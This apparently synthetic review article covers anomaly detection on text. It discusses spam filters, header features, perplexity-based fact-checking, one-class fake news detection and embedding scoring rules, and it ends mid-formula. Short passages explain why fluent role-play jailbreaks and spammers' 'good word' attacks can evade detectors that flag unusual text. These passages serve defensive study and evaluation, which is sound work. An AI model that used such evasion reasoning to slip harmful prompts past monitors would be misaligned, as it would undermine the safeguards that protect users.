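# Anomaly detection on text, from spam filtering to language model outputs and internal states

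## What counts as an anomaly in text

Anomaly detection means finding items that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it to flag card payments that look unusual for the customer, and factories use it to detect when a machine has begun to fail. When it is applied to text, a program learns what ordinary writing looks like, such as legitimate email or the questions people usually ask a chatbot, and flags whatever differs from it. The main advantage is that nobody has to supply examples of what the program should catch. This matters because spammers change their wording and attackers invent new tricks, while ordinary messages are always available.

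Statisticians were already writing formal definitions of anomalies, which they called "discordant observations", in the nineteenth century, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020). Researchers first applied anomaly detection to text to find spam and misinformation, using word counts as data. Later they applied it to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. Now they also apply it to the answers large language models write and the numbers these models compute internally. Most of this work aims to catch something harmful. It therefore assumes that harmful text is unusual, which the definition of an anomaly doesn't guarantee.

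### A normal set, a score and a threshold

A detector usually has three parts. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) lists them as a model of the normal data, a measure of how well a new item fits that model, and a rule that compares the measure with a threshold. The normal set is the examples from which the detector learns what to treat as normal. The anomaly score is the measure of fit, reversed so that a higher number means a worse fit.

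Ruff and colleagues make this exact with probability theory. Suppose that normal data follow some distribution with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are then the points where that density is low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a cut-off small enough that normal data rarely fall below it. An operator who picks $\tau$ so that 5% of normal texts land in $\mathcal{A}$ accepts a 5% false alarm rate. The definition also relies on the concentration assumption that most normal data lie in a bounded and fairly small region, while anomalies may appear anywhere outside it.

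Nobody knows $p^+$ for email or for chatbot questions, so detectors have to estimate it, or some stand-in for it, from a sample. Two collections of test data for text detectors define the task in terms of such a sample. In *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the task is to take a corpus of texts and find a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$ that gives each text a number, higher for greater deviation. In *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026), "all or most" texts in the corpus follow an unknown normal pattern $P$, and the task is to build a detector that decides whether a new text is in $P$. A threshold turns scores into decisions, and a common way to set one without any anomalies is to score some fresh normal texts and choose the value that lets 95% of them pass.

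Neither definition mentions harm or specifies $P$, so people choose $P$ themselves, sometimes rather arbitrarily. For a collection of news items called AG News, Li and colleagues made the "World" category the anomalous one and removed enough of its items to make it rare. One of the anomalies they print is a report that U.S. stocks should open modestly higher on Tuesday, which is an ordinary sentence and reads more like business news than world news. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same collection but treats each of the four categories as normal in turn, with the others cut to 5% of the data, so world news is normal in one of its splits. Although negative film reviews are not unusual, Xiao and Fan treat them as anomalous and positive ones as normal.

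### What the detector learns from

Researchers use the term "anomaly detection" for work with three forms of training data, though the term fits some better than others.

In one-class detection, the detector is trained only on normal examples. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, describe the task as drawing a boundary around one well-sampled class when the other class is absent or badly sampled. This is harder than ordinary classification because the data constrain only one side of the boundary and don't show how tightly it should fit in each direction.

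More often the data are an unlabelled mixture, mostly normal but with some unnoticed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the mixture as $(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}^+ + \eta\,\mathbb{P}^-$, where $\mathbb{P}^+$ is the distribution of normal data, $\mathbb{P}^-$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the share of contamination. As $\eta$ grows, the learned boundary expands to include anomalies it should exclude. For example, a detector trained on a mailbox with undetected spam learns that some spam is normal. Ruff and colleagues consider guaranteed-clean normal sets rather rare, and treat the clean and slightly contaminated cases as practically the same problem.

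When every example is labelled normal or anomalous and both groups are well represented, Ruff and colleagues consider the task classification, not anomaly detection "in the strict sense". A classifier learns what separates two known groups, so it can't properly handle an input that belongs to neither. Khan and Madden give the example of a program trained to tell fruits from vegetables, which will label a cat as one or the other. A supervised probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers with labelled examples of both classes, has the same weakness. It may well still outperform a one-class detector on the kinds of harm in its training data.

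Some researchers use the term more loosely. *TripletAD* (2026) trains on a few labelled anomalies among many normal samples and is still called weakly supervised anomaly detection. The term "semi-supervised" is even less consistent, since some researchers use it for training on normal examples only and others for training on data with a handful of labels. The strict sense is more useful because testing a method that learned from labelled examples of its target doesn't show whether it can work without them.

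A detector fitted only to normal data can still depend on labelled anomalies. Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, fitted a one-class detector to 20 normal prompts about artificial intelligence, then chose its threshold using another 20 labelled prompts, half of them off-topic. Testing, at least, always requires some anomalies. Khan and Madden point out that normal examples can only be used to estimate how often a detector raises a false alarm; estimating how often it misses anomalies requires real ones.

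### Unusual, new, hostile and harmful

Some authors use "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" as synonyms, but Ruff and colleagues distinguish them. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense (it comes from another distribution), a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because much the same methods find all three, but it is worth keeping when the goal is to police text.

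Suppose the normal set for a programming assistant is a year of its users' requests. A question about a payroll program in COBOL, a language from 1959, is an outlier because it is rare but comes from the same users with the same purpose as the other requests. A question about a software library released last week is a novelty because the normal set contains nothing like it. Such questions will be routine next month, so it makes sense to update the normal set.

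A request for a margarita recipe, one of the off-topic prompts that Pan used, is harmless but out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or topic than the normal set. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained to summarise news receives a cooking recipe. The model could confidently write nonsense, so the paper suggests telling the user that the model can give no output.

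Adversarial text is written to make a system fail. For example, a tester might add a comment that misdescribes an ordinary Python function, to see whether the assistant trusts the comment over the code. The prompt is adversarial, but it is on topic, resembles neighbouring prompts and hurts nobody. Harmful text does damage or helps someone do it. A polite request for a script that copies a browser's stored passwords and uploads them to a server is harmful, but it is not adversarial, off topic or unlike neighbouring prompts. It contains no trick, and it uses the same vocabulary of files, folders and uploads as many backup scripts.

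*Trust The Typical* (2026) instead treats adversarial prompts as out-of-distribution "by definition", on the grounds that they must deviate from natural language. It counts jailbreaks among them, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. This definition fails because a jailbreak written as a role-play can be fluent English throughout. Most jailbreaks may be far from ordinary prompts, but that has to be measured.

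Ordinary requests don't always fit the concentration assumption, which holds that normal data sit close together. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real prompts to coding assistants and grouped their embeddings by topic with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm left 32,835 prompts, 52.4% of the total, outside every group, partly because the settings required at least 520 prompts for a group. Still, a detector that treated distance from the main topics as suspicious would have flagged many ordinary prompts.

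Text can be out-of-distribution in more than one way, and a detector can be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift, where the setting or style changes (book reviews instead of film reviews), from semantic shift, where the content belongs to a new category (a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system). The experiments compared a detector that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability with one that flags text a classifier labels with low confidence. The language model detector did better on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets with background shift, and the classifier detector did better on both pairs with semantic shift.

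For large language models, whether a text is anomalous also depends on which distribution is meant. These models are trained on so much of the web that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes, the line between what is inside and outside their training data has blurred. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on clean children's stories, to which typing errors are entirely foreign. Almost nothing is that foreign to a commercial model's training data. The margarita recipe is out-of-distribution relative to the programming assistant's normal set, though the underlying model was surely trained on plenty of cocktail recipes.

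### From text to vectors

Most detectors work with distances or densities, so they need text in the form of numbers. A language model supplies these numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 6,400 vectors. In the Llama 3 model that Xiao and Fan used, each vector has 4,096 entries.

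An embedding is one vector that stands for the whole text. To get it from per-token vectors one has to pool them, and the simplest way is to take the mean over the $S$ tokens:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} z_s$$

Xiao and Fan also tried a weighted mean, in which some tokens count for more than others, and the vector of the end-of-sequence token alone. The last token is a natural choice in a model that reads from left to right, because only there has the model taken in everything. Their complete detector is a chain of three steps,

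$$f(s) = h(\mathrm{Pooling}(\mathbf{M}(s)))$$

where $\mathbf{M}$ is the language model and $h$ is any rule that sorts vectors into normal and anomalous, for instance by distance to the nearest normal examples.

Pooling loses information. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by a vector of two numbers. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token of an anomalous text resembles any normal token, yet both kinds of text average out to roughly (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the averages cannot tell them apart. Real texts are less contrived, but averaging also dilutes the signal from one strange sentence in a long, ordinary message.

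### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal text, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, replaces the false positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are anomalies. Random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of anomalies in the test data, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. Xiao and Fan recommend AUPRC where anomalies are rare and AUROC where the classes are roughly balanced.

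The true positive rate at 5% false positives is closer to what an operator experiences. It fixes the threshold so that the detector flags one normal text in twenty, and reports the share of anomalies caught. A decent AUROC can hide a poor result here. In one of the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, a standard detector had to tell the articles a news summariser was trained on from those of another news collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, but at the threshold that let 95% of the familiar articles pass, 64% of the foreign ones passed too. It caught 36%. (Their own label for the 64% is a "false positive rate", because they count normal text as the positive class. Papers differ on this, and the same abbreviation can mean opposite things.)

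An operator can't work out from these rates alone how many alarms will be genuine, because that also depends on how common the anomalies are. If 100 of 100,000 texts are harmful, a detector that catches 70% of them with a 5% false positive rate will raise 70 genuine alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
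| Total | 5,065 | 94,935 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,065 flagged texts, 70 are harmful, or about 1.4%. A reviewer would read about 72 texts for each harmful one, and another 30 harmful texts would go unflagged.

Anomalies are rarely this scarce in test sets. Li and colleagues train on 70% of the normal texts and test on the rest together with all the anomalies. Their AG News test set therefore has 3,780 anomalies and some 28,300 normal items, or nearly 12% anomalies. A detector with the same two rates would be correct in about 65% of its flags on this test set. For half its flags to be correct on the 100,000 texts, it would have to find its 70 harmful ones with no more than 70 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.07%.

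## Spam and misinformation as departures from normal messages

Most filters for spam and misinformation are supervised classifiers, trained on labelled examples of normal and abnormal messages. Beaman and Isah (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Emails using Machine Learning and Header Information*, call supervised learning by far the most popular approach to classifying email. According to Niskanen, Sipola and Väänänen (2023), in *Latest Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, most research on fake news also relies on two-class classification, which needs a large and balanced set of labelled articles.

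A smaller line of research avoids much of this labelling by training detectors on one class only.

### Sorting news documents with one class

Manevitz and Yousef (2001) ran an early experiment of this kind on a standard collection of Reuters news documents, rather than on spam or misinformation. In *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, they studied how a program trained only on relevant documents could pick out other relevant ones. They treated the relevant documents as normal and everything else as anomalies.

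They tested two versions of the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary around the normal examples. One followed a design by Schölkopf and colleagues, and the other treated outlying training documents as examples of the missing second class. They compared these with one-class versions of naive Bayes, nearest neighbour and the Rocchio method, which compares a document with an average of the normal ones. They also tested a neural network with a narrow "bottleneck" layer that forces it to compress each document. Such a network learns to rebuild normal documents from their compressed form, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

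The Schölkopf version beat every method except the neural network, which it roughly matched and occasionally trailed. But its results depended heavily on the kernel, the function an SVM uses to compare two documents, and on how the documents were turned into numbers. Manevitz and Yousef tried binary vectors, which record only whether each word occurs, as well as tf-idf, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection, and a variant they called "Hadamard". They wrote that the SVM was sensitive to these choices "in ways which are not well understood", and considered the neural network more robust for the time being. A follow-up, *One-class document classification via Neural Networks*, again favoured the network and found that applying the Hadamard transformation before training improved retrieval substantially.

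Wu, Srihari and Zheng (2004), in *Document Representation for One-Class SVM*, attributed most of the earlier poor results of one-class SVMs on text to how words were weighted. With a modified representation, their one-class SVM reached up to 95% of the performance of a two-class SVM, a much better best case than earlier work had suggested. The one-class SVM trained on only a small portion of the positive examples, while the two-class SVM used the whole labelled dataset.

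Weighting probably matters more for a one-class SVM because it has no labels to learn from. A two-class SVM can partly correct a bad weighting by using the labels to learn which words separate the groups. Tf-idf also gives low weight to words that appear in most documents, and if it is computed on the normal set alone, those may be the words that characterise normal text.

### A spam filter that learns from legitimate mail

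In *Anomaly-Based Spam Filtering* (2011), Santos, Laorden and colleagues described their email filter as the first to use anomaly detection against spam. They argued that it needs only legitimate messages, so it could learn from a user's inbox.

The filter reads the subject and body of each email and ignores the sender and time. It removes stop words such as "a" and "the", then gives word $i$ in email $j$ the tf-idf weight

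$$w_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_k m_{kj}} \cdot \frac{|E|}{|\{e \in E : t_i \in e\}|}$$

The first fraction is the word's count in the email divided by the email's total word count. The second is the number of emails in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Many versions of tf-idf take the logarithm of the second fraction, but the paper's formula doesn't. If "invoice" makes up 2 of an email's 100 words and appears in one out of every 50 emails, its weight is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$.

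Each email thus becomes a vector with one number per word. To compare two emails, the filter uses either the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between their weights, or the Euclidean distance, which is the length of a straight line between them:

$$d_M(x,y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i| \qquad d_E(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Two emails that differ by 3 on one word and by 4 on another are 7 apart in Manhattan distance and 5 apart in Euclidean distance.

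The filter computes the distance from a new email to every legitimate email in the normal set, then reduces these thousands of distances to one anomaly score. Santos and colleagues tried the mean, the minimum and the maximum. Under the minimum rule, an email passes if it closely resembles at least one legitimate message. Under the mean rule, it has to be reasonably close to the legitimate messages on average. The maximum rule uses only the distance to the legitimate message that the email resembles least.

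The first test used SpamAssassin, a public collection with 4,150 legitimate emails and 1,896 spam messages. In each of five runs, the filter learned from 3,320 legitimate emails and was tested on the other 830 and all the spam. The best setting, which combined Manhattan distance, the minimum rule and a threshold of 1.32493, had a precision of 95.40% and a recall of 93.86%.

The second collection, Ling Spam, mixes 480 spam messages with 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list about linguistics. Euclidean distance with the mean rule and a threshold of 2.59319 worked best here, with 92.82% precision and 91.58% recall.

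The combination that scored best on each dataset did little better on the other than flagging every message. Santos and colleagues ranked the combinations by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Manhattan distance with the minimum rule, the best combination on SpamAssassin, reached at most 69.8% on Ling Spam, where flagging every message would have given about 66.6%. The best combination on Ling Spam reached at most 85.6% on SpamAssassin, compared with 82.0% for flagging every message. Someone with only legitimate mail could not have known which combination to use.

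### How much the filter relied on labelled spam

The filter also used labelled spam, which weakens the claim that it needs only legitimate mail. Its normal set contained only legitimate mail, but Santos and colleagues weighted each word by its information gain, a measure of how much the word helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail. They calculated these weights from both collections, spam included, so labelled spam helped determine which differences from the normal set counted most. They used the same measure to choose the 1,000 words that represented each SpamAssassin email.

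Santos and colleagues also used the labels of the test messages to set their thresholds. They set the lowest of the ten as high as it could go without letting any spam through, and the highest as low as it could go without flagging any legitimate mail. They reported the best result among the ten. Their results are therefore probably somewhat better than a new user could expect.

The precision of 95.40% should also be compared with the 69.6% that a program would have achieved by flagging every message, since spam made up 1,896 of the 2,726 test messages in each SpamAssassin run.

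The share of legitimate mail that the filter flagged is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published figures. The filter caught 93.86% of 1,896 spam messages, or about 1,780. If these were 95.40% of its flags, it flagged about 1,865 messages in total, including about 86 of the 830 legitimate emails, or 10.3%. The same calculation gives about 7% for Ling Spam. The following table shows the results for other thresholds on SpamAssassin, again with Manhattan distance and the minimum rule.

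| Threshold | Spam caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 98.9% | 31.5% |
| 1.325 | 93.9% | 10.3% |
| 1.752 | 79.9% | 3.9% |
| 2.179 | 54.1% | 1.4% |
| 3.040 | 11.3% | 0% |

At 5% false positives, the filter would therefore catch between 80% and 94% of spam. It does distinguish spam from legitimate email, but few people would accept a filter that hides one legitimate email in twenty.

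Spam also made up most email. Santos and colleagues cite a figure of 87.6% at the time. Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive in that proportion and the filter performs as it did at its best setting. It would flag about 822 of the 876 spam messages and 13 of the 124 legitimate ones. Precision would exceed 98% because most of the messages were spam. Yet the user would lose about a tenth of their legitimate mail, and about a third of the messages reaching the inbox would still be spam.

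So spam was anomalous only relative to the normal set that Santos and colleagues chose. They noted that legitimate email was the anomaly at such proportions, and left the choice of which kind to treat as anomalous for future work. A detector trained on unsorted mail would have learned mostly from spam. Bulk mailing makes this worse because thousands of near-identical copies form a dense cluster, and a detector that relies on the concentration assumption treats dense clusters as normal. Training on an inbox avoids the problem only if the user or another filter has already removed the spam.

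Spammers can also make their messages less unusual. In a "good word" attack, they append words that are common in legitimate mail. This could work because adding 100 harmless words to a 100-word message halves the tf-idf weight of every original word. Spammers can also split up telltale words or replace them with synonyms. The filter treats "buy" and "purchase" as unrelated, a weakness that embeddings largely avoid. To counter good word attacks, Santos and colleagues suggest dividing an email into segments and flagging the whole email if any segment looks like spam, though they did not test this.

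### Unusual headers instead of unusual words

Every email has a header, which records details such as the sender, the date and the servers that passed the message along. A spammer can forge many of these details, but the record of servers is harder to fake. Spam filters can use header features whatever language the message is in, and even when its text is hidden in an image.

Beaman and Isah built a detector that uses only email headers. They extracted 94 features, including whether a field was missing, how many servers had handled the email, and whether the domain names in different fields matched. Their legitimate mail and spam came from a collection of about 75,000 emails that one server received over roughly three months in 2007. For phishing, where the sender poses as a trusted source to cause harm, they used 1,288 emails from 2017 to 2020.

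Researchers trained a one-class SVM on legitimate mail only, and several supervised classifiers on labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail. Random forest, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, was among the best.

| Method | Accuracy on spam | Spam caught | Accuracy on phishing | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 89.3% | 80.1% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.2% |

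The gap in accuracy on spam is about ten percentage points, but the gap in missed spam is larger. The one-class SVM missed one spam message in five, while random forest missed about one in 650. When labelled examples of the same kind of spam exist, there is little reason not to use them.

Still, the one-class result is respectable. Half of the test set was legitimate mail, so the detector's 98.3% precision on spam implies that it flagged only about 1.4% of legitimate mail. At a similar false positive rate, the word-based filter of Santos and colleagues caught 54% of the SpamAssassin spam. This comparison is loose because the two collections differ. However, Beaman and Isah also cite an earlier anomaly detector that used the words of the same 2007 emails, and it missed 43% of the spam while flagging 8.4% of the legitimate mail. Headers seem to be more useful to a one-class detector than word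 counts.

The one-class SVM wasn't entirely free of labels either. Beaman and Isah selected its top 30 features for the spam test by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much performance fell, which normally requires labelled spam.

The phishing result has a more serious problem, because the legitimate and phishing emails came from different servers and were at least ten years apart, so a detector could have separated them by age or origin. Beaman and Isah acknowledge this and, to reduce the risk, used only features that check whether domain names match, which should depend less on the server. The problem is particularly bad for one-class detection, because a detector that flags any departure from 2007 mail could also flag a legitimate email from 2020.

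### False claims and perplexity

For misinformation, one approach replaces the normal set of everyday messages with a set of trusted statements. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, proposed that a language model trained on reliable evidence would find false claims more surprising than true ones. Perplexity measures this surprise. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

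$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. As an illustration, Lee and colleagues take the phrase "5G communication transmits". A model grounded in true text gave the next word "information" a probability of 0.7, and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002.

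Lee and colleagues first searched for evidence on each claim, using scientific articles for medical claims and material gathered by fact-checkers for political ones. They took the ten sentences whose words best matched the claim, discarded unreliable ones such as quotes from social media posts, and kept the top three. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from before the pandemic, on the evidence for all the claims together. They computed the perplexity of each claim and marked claims whose perplexity exceeded a threshold as false.

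In some examples, false claims had higher perplexity than true ones, as the researchers had hoped. The claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets had a perplexity of 5.8, while the claim that ordering products from overseas will give a person COVID-19 had a perplexity of 556.2. But the evidence for the droplet claim included the sentence "The main mode of COVID-19 transmission is via respiratory droplets", which is nearly identical to the claim. Low perplexity may only mean that a claim uses the wording of the evidence.

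The overall results were weaker. One test set had 142 scientific claims, of which 101 were false, and the other had 340 mostly political claims, of which 263 were false. A program that always answered "false" would therefore be right more than 70% of the time on each set.

| Measure | Scientific claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always answering "false" | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy, perplexity | 75.4% | 74.4% |
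| F-measure for false claims, always answering "false" | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| F-measure for false claims, perplexity | 83.1% | 84.2% |

On political claims, the method was therefore less accurate than always answering "false". Perplexity did carry some information. Its F-measure, averaged over true and false claims, was 69.8% on one set and 58.8% on the other, compared with about 42% and 44% for always answering "false". But labels helped here too, since Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds by cross-validation on labelled claims and reported the length of training that worked best.

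Such a method may still be useful when few labelled claims exist on a topic. The best supervised model on political claims reached 80.3% accuracy after learning from about 10,000 labelled claims of the same type, but its accuracy fell to 42.3% on scientific claims, which were unlike its training data. At the start of a pandemic, nobody has 10,000 labelled claims about the new disease. A later paper, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021), presented perplexity as a few-shot method, one that learns from a handful of labelled examples, which is more accurate than calling it unsupervised.

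Even with perfect evidence, perplexity can fail to separate false claims from true ones. Another of the true claims, that there was no vaccine against COVID-19, had a perplexity of 8.4. It was correct in June 2020 and wrong within a year, but a model trained on the old evidence would still give it the same low score. That model would have given a higher score to the first report of a successful vaccine, although the report was true.

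### Fake news as the normal class

Other researchers have trained on fake news instead. Lakzaei, Haghir Chehreghani and Bagheri (2024), in *LOSS-GAT*, start with some articles that fact-checkers or other annotators have labelled fake, and a larger number of unlabelled articles, both fake and real. Their one-class baselines treat fake news as normal and real news as the anomaly, because only fake articles are labelled. This requires fake articles to resemble one another more than they resemble real ones, but not to be rare or strange.

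The plain one-class detectors gave poor results. The table shows accuracy when 10% of the fake articles had labels. Fake and real news were about equally common in these four collections, so guessing would score about 50%. "Nearest neighbours" measures an article's distance to similar fake articles, and "k-means" measures its distance to the centres of clusters of fake articles. Random forest was trained on labelled examples of both fake and real news.

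| Method | Fake.Br | Fact-checked News | Fake News Detection | Fake News Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 52.3% | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.7% | 57.0% | 48.3% | 62.2% |
| K-means | 48.9% | 54.5% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Random forest | 73.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| LOSS-GAT | 74.1% | 91.6% | 83.3% | 82.2% |

These figures are optimistic for every method, because Lakzaei and colleagues ran each one with many parameter settings and kept the highest score from each repetition. Even with this advantage, the one-class detectors scored close to chance on Fake.Br, a collection of Portuguese articles. Niskanen and colleagues also report in their review that the choice of dataset and parameters notably affects one-class methods in news classification.

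LOSS-GAT itself did better than random forest, though it is one-class only in its first step. It represents each article as a vector and links it to its five to seven nearest neighbours, which gives a network with an adjacency matrix $A$. The method then measures how closely two articles $i$ and $j$ are connected by counting the paths between them, with longer paths counting for less:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \alpha^h (A^h)_{ij}$$

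Here $\alpha$ is a small number and $(A^h)_{ij}$ is the number of paths of length $h$. Unlabelled articles with the strongest connections to known fake news get the provisional label "fake", and those with the weakest get "real". A neural network trained on these provisional labels assigns new ones, and a second network trained on a sample of the new labels makes the final decision.

In effect, LOSS-GAT picks likely examples of the missing class and then trains a two-class classifier. It also learns from the same unlabelled articles it is tested on. This may be a sensible way to reduce labelling, but its success is not evidence that fake news is unusual.

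### Text that imitates real news

Spammers usually have to ask readers for something, so their messages contain an offer or a link, along with sales vocabulary that is rare on a mailing list about linguistics. The writer of a fake news article only needs readers to believe it, and they are more likely to do so if it looks like real news. The writer can use the same kinds of headlines, quotations and place names as a reporter.

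Whether a statement is true also depends on the world, and a small change in wording can make a true statement false. One political claim in the collection by Lee and colleagues was that Texas had one of the country's lowest coronavirus death rates. Replacing "lowest" with "highest" reverses the claim's meaning, but both versions are ordinary sentences. In a 500-word article, this edit would barely change a vector of word counts, so a true article and its altered copy could well be each other's nearest neighbours.

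Real news can also be unusual, since reporters look for uncommon events. A detector that flags departures from last year's articles would tend to flag the first accurate reports of a new virus and miss an invented quote in a routine election story. Such a detector is likely to make mistakes on the stories where accuracy matters most.

Fake news can still be distinguished from real news in practice. The random forest results show that the vectors of fake and real articles differ in ways a classifier can learn. Dogo (2023), in *Exploring text representations for online misinformation*, compared the topics in an article's first five sentences with those in the rest and found that the mix of topics changes differently in fake and authentic articles. But articles also differ by subject, length and author, and these differences may be much larger than the ones related to truth. A classifier can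 learn from labels which differences matter, but a one-class detector doesn't have these labels, so it can easily give an honest article on an obscure subject a higher anomaly score than a fake one on a common subject.

A phishing email that copies a bank's wording is closer to fake news than to an advertisement for pills, and its header may reveal more than its text. The evidence of misinformation is also sometimes entirely outside the text. Dogo describes "false context", in which people share genuine content with misleading information about where or when it comes from. During an earthquake in Sicily in 2014, for example, people circulated news of an earthquake from 1908. The news was genuine, so a detector would have needed its date to find anything wrong.

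## How a detector scores an embedded text

A detector that uses word counts treats "My doctor prescribed penicillin" and "A physician gave me antibiotics" as unrelated, despite their similar meanings, because they share no words. Embeddings largely solve this problem by placing texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then needs a rule that turns an embedding's position into a score, and each rule is based on a different assumption about how normal texts are arranged.

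### From word counts to embeddings

The first methods to move beyond word counts gave every word its own vector. GloVe, a method from Stanford University, computes these vectors from how often words occur near one another in a large collection of text. "Doctor" and "physician" both tend to occur near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors are similar. Averaging the vectors of a text's words gives an embedding of the text. In the version of GloVe that Xiao and Fan tested, each vector has 300 numbers, while a word-count vector has one for every word in the vocabulary.

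GloVe gives "bank" the same vector in "river bank" and "bank account". BERT, a language model from 2018, computes each token's vector from the words on both sides of it, so the two uses of "bank" get different vectors. Large language models also compute vectors from context, and their vectors are longer. The version of BERT that Xiao and Fan use has 1,024 numbers per vector, while the Llama and Mistral models they use have 4,096. In 2019, Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues wrote in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* that existing methods still typically relied on word counts.

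A model trained only to predict the next token has not been directly trained to give similar texts similar vectors. Xiao and Fan therefore also tested versions with contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, which has little to do with whether the text is true or harmful. For example, replacing "lowest" with "highest" in the claim about Texas will usually move its embedding only slightly. The choice of embedding model also matters. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Perspective* that each model is biased towards its training texts. Different models also arrange the same texts in differently shaped clouds of points, so it is hard to predict which scoring rule will suit which model.

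### Distance to the nearest normal texts

The simplest rule measures how far a new text is from its neighbours in the normal set. If $x$ is the embedding of the new text and $x_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th closest normal embedding, the k-nearest-neighbour score is

$$s_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Xiao and Fan set $k$ to 3. A value above 1 gives some protection against a contaminated normal set. If the normal set contains one spam message by mistake, an exact copy of that message would score zero with $k=1$, but with $k=3$ it would need two more close neighbours to pass as normal.

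This rule relies on anomalies lying where normal texts are sparse, and it applies the same standard of sparseness everywhere. Suppose an airline's chatbot receives thousands of nearly identical baggage questions, typically 0.1 apart, and a few hundred varied complaints, typically 1.0 apart. A strange baggage question that lies 0.5 from its neighbours scores 0.5, while an ordinary complaint scores 1.0. Any threshold that catches the strange question also flags most complaints.

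The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a text's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest normal texts to $x$, and $d_k(o)$ the distance from a normal text $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The rule first computes a local density, then a ratio of densities:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x) = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \max\{ d_k(o), \lVert x - o \rVert \} \right)^{-1} \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}$$

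The density is one divided by an average distance, and the maximum keeps it from becoming huge when two texts have almost the same embedding. The strange baggage question has a density of about $1/0.5 = 2$ and its neighbours have about $1/0.1 = 10$, so its LOF is about 5. The complaint and its neighbours all have a density of about 1, so its LOF is about 1, the value for a text that is exactly as isolated as its neighbours.

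LOF assumes that a normal text has about the same density around it as its neighbours do, but this can also be true of repeated spam. Xiao and Fan used 30 neighbours. At that setting, if the normal set contained 40 near-copies of one spam message, their nearest neighbours would be each other, and another copy would score near 1, as a normal text would.

### Boundaries and random splits

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal set. It uses a function $\phi$ to map each embedding into another space, then looks for a plane that separates the normal texts from the origin with the widest possible margin:

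$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

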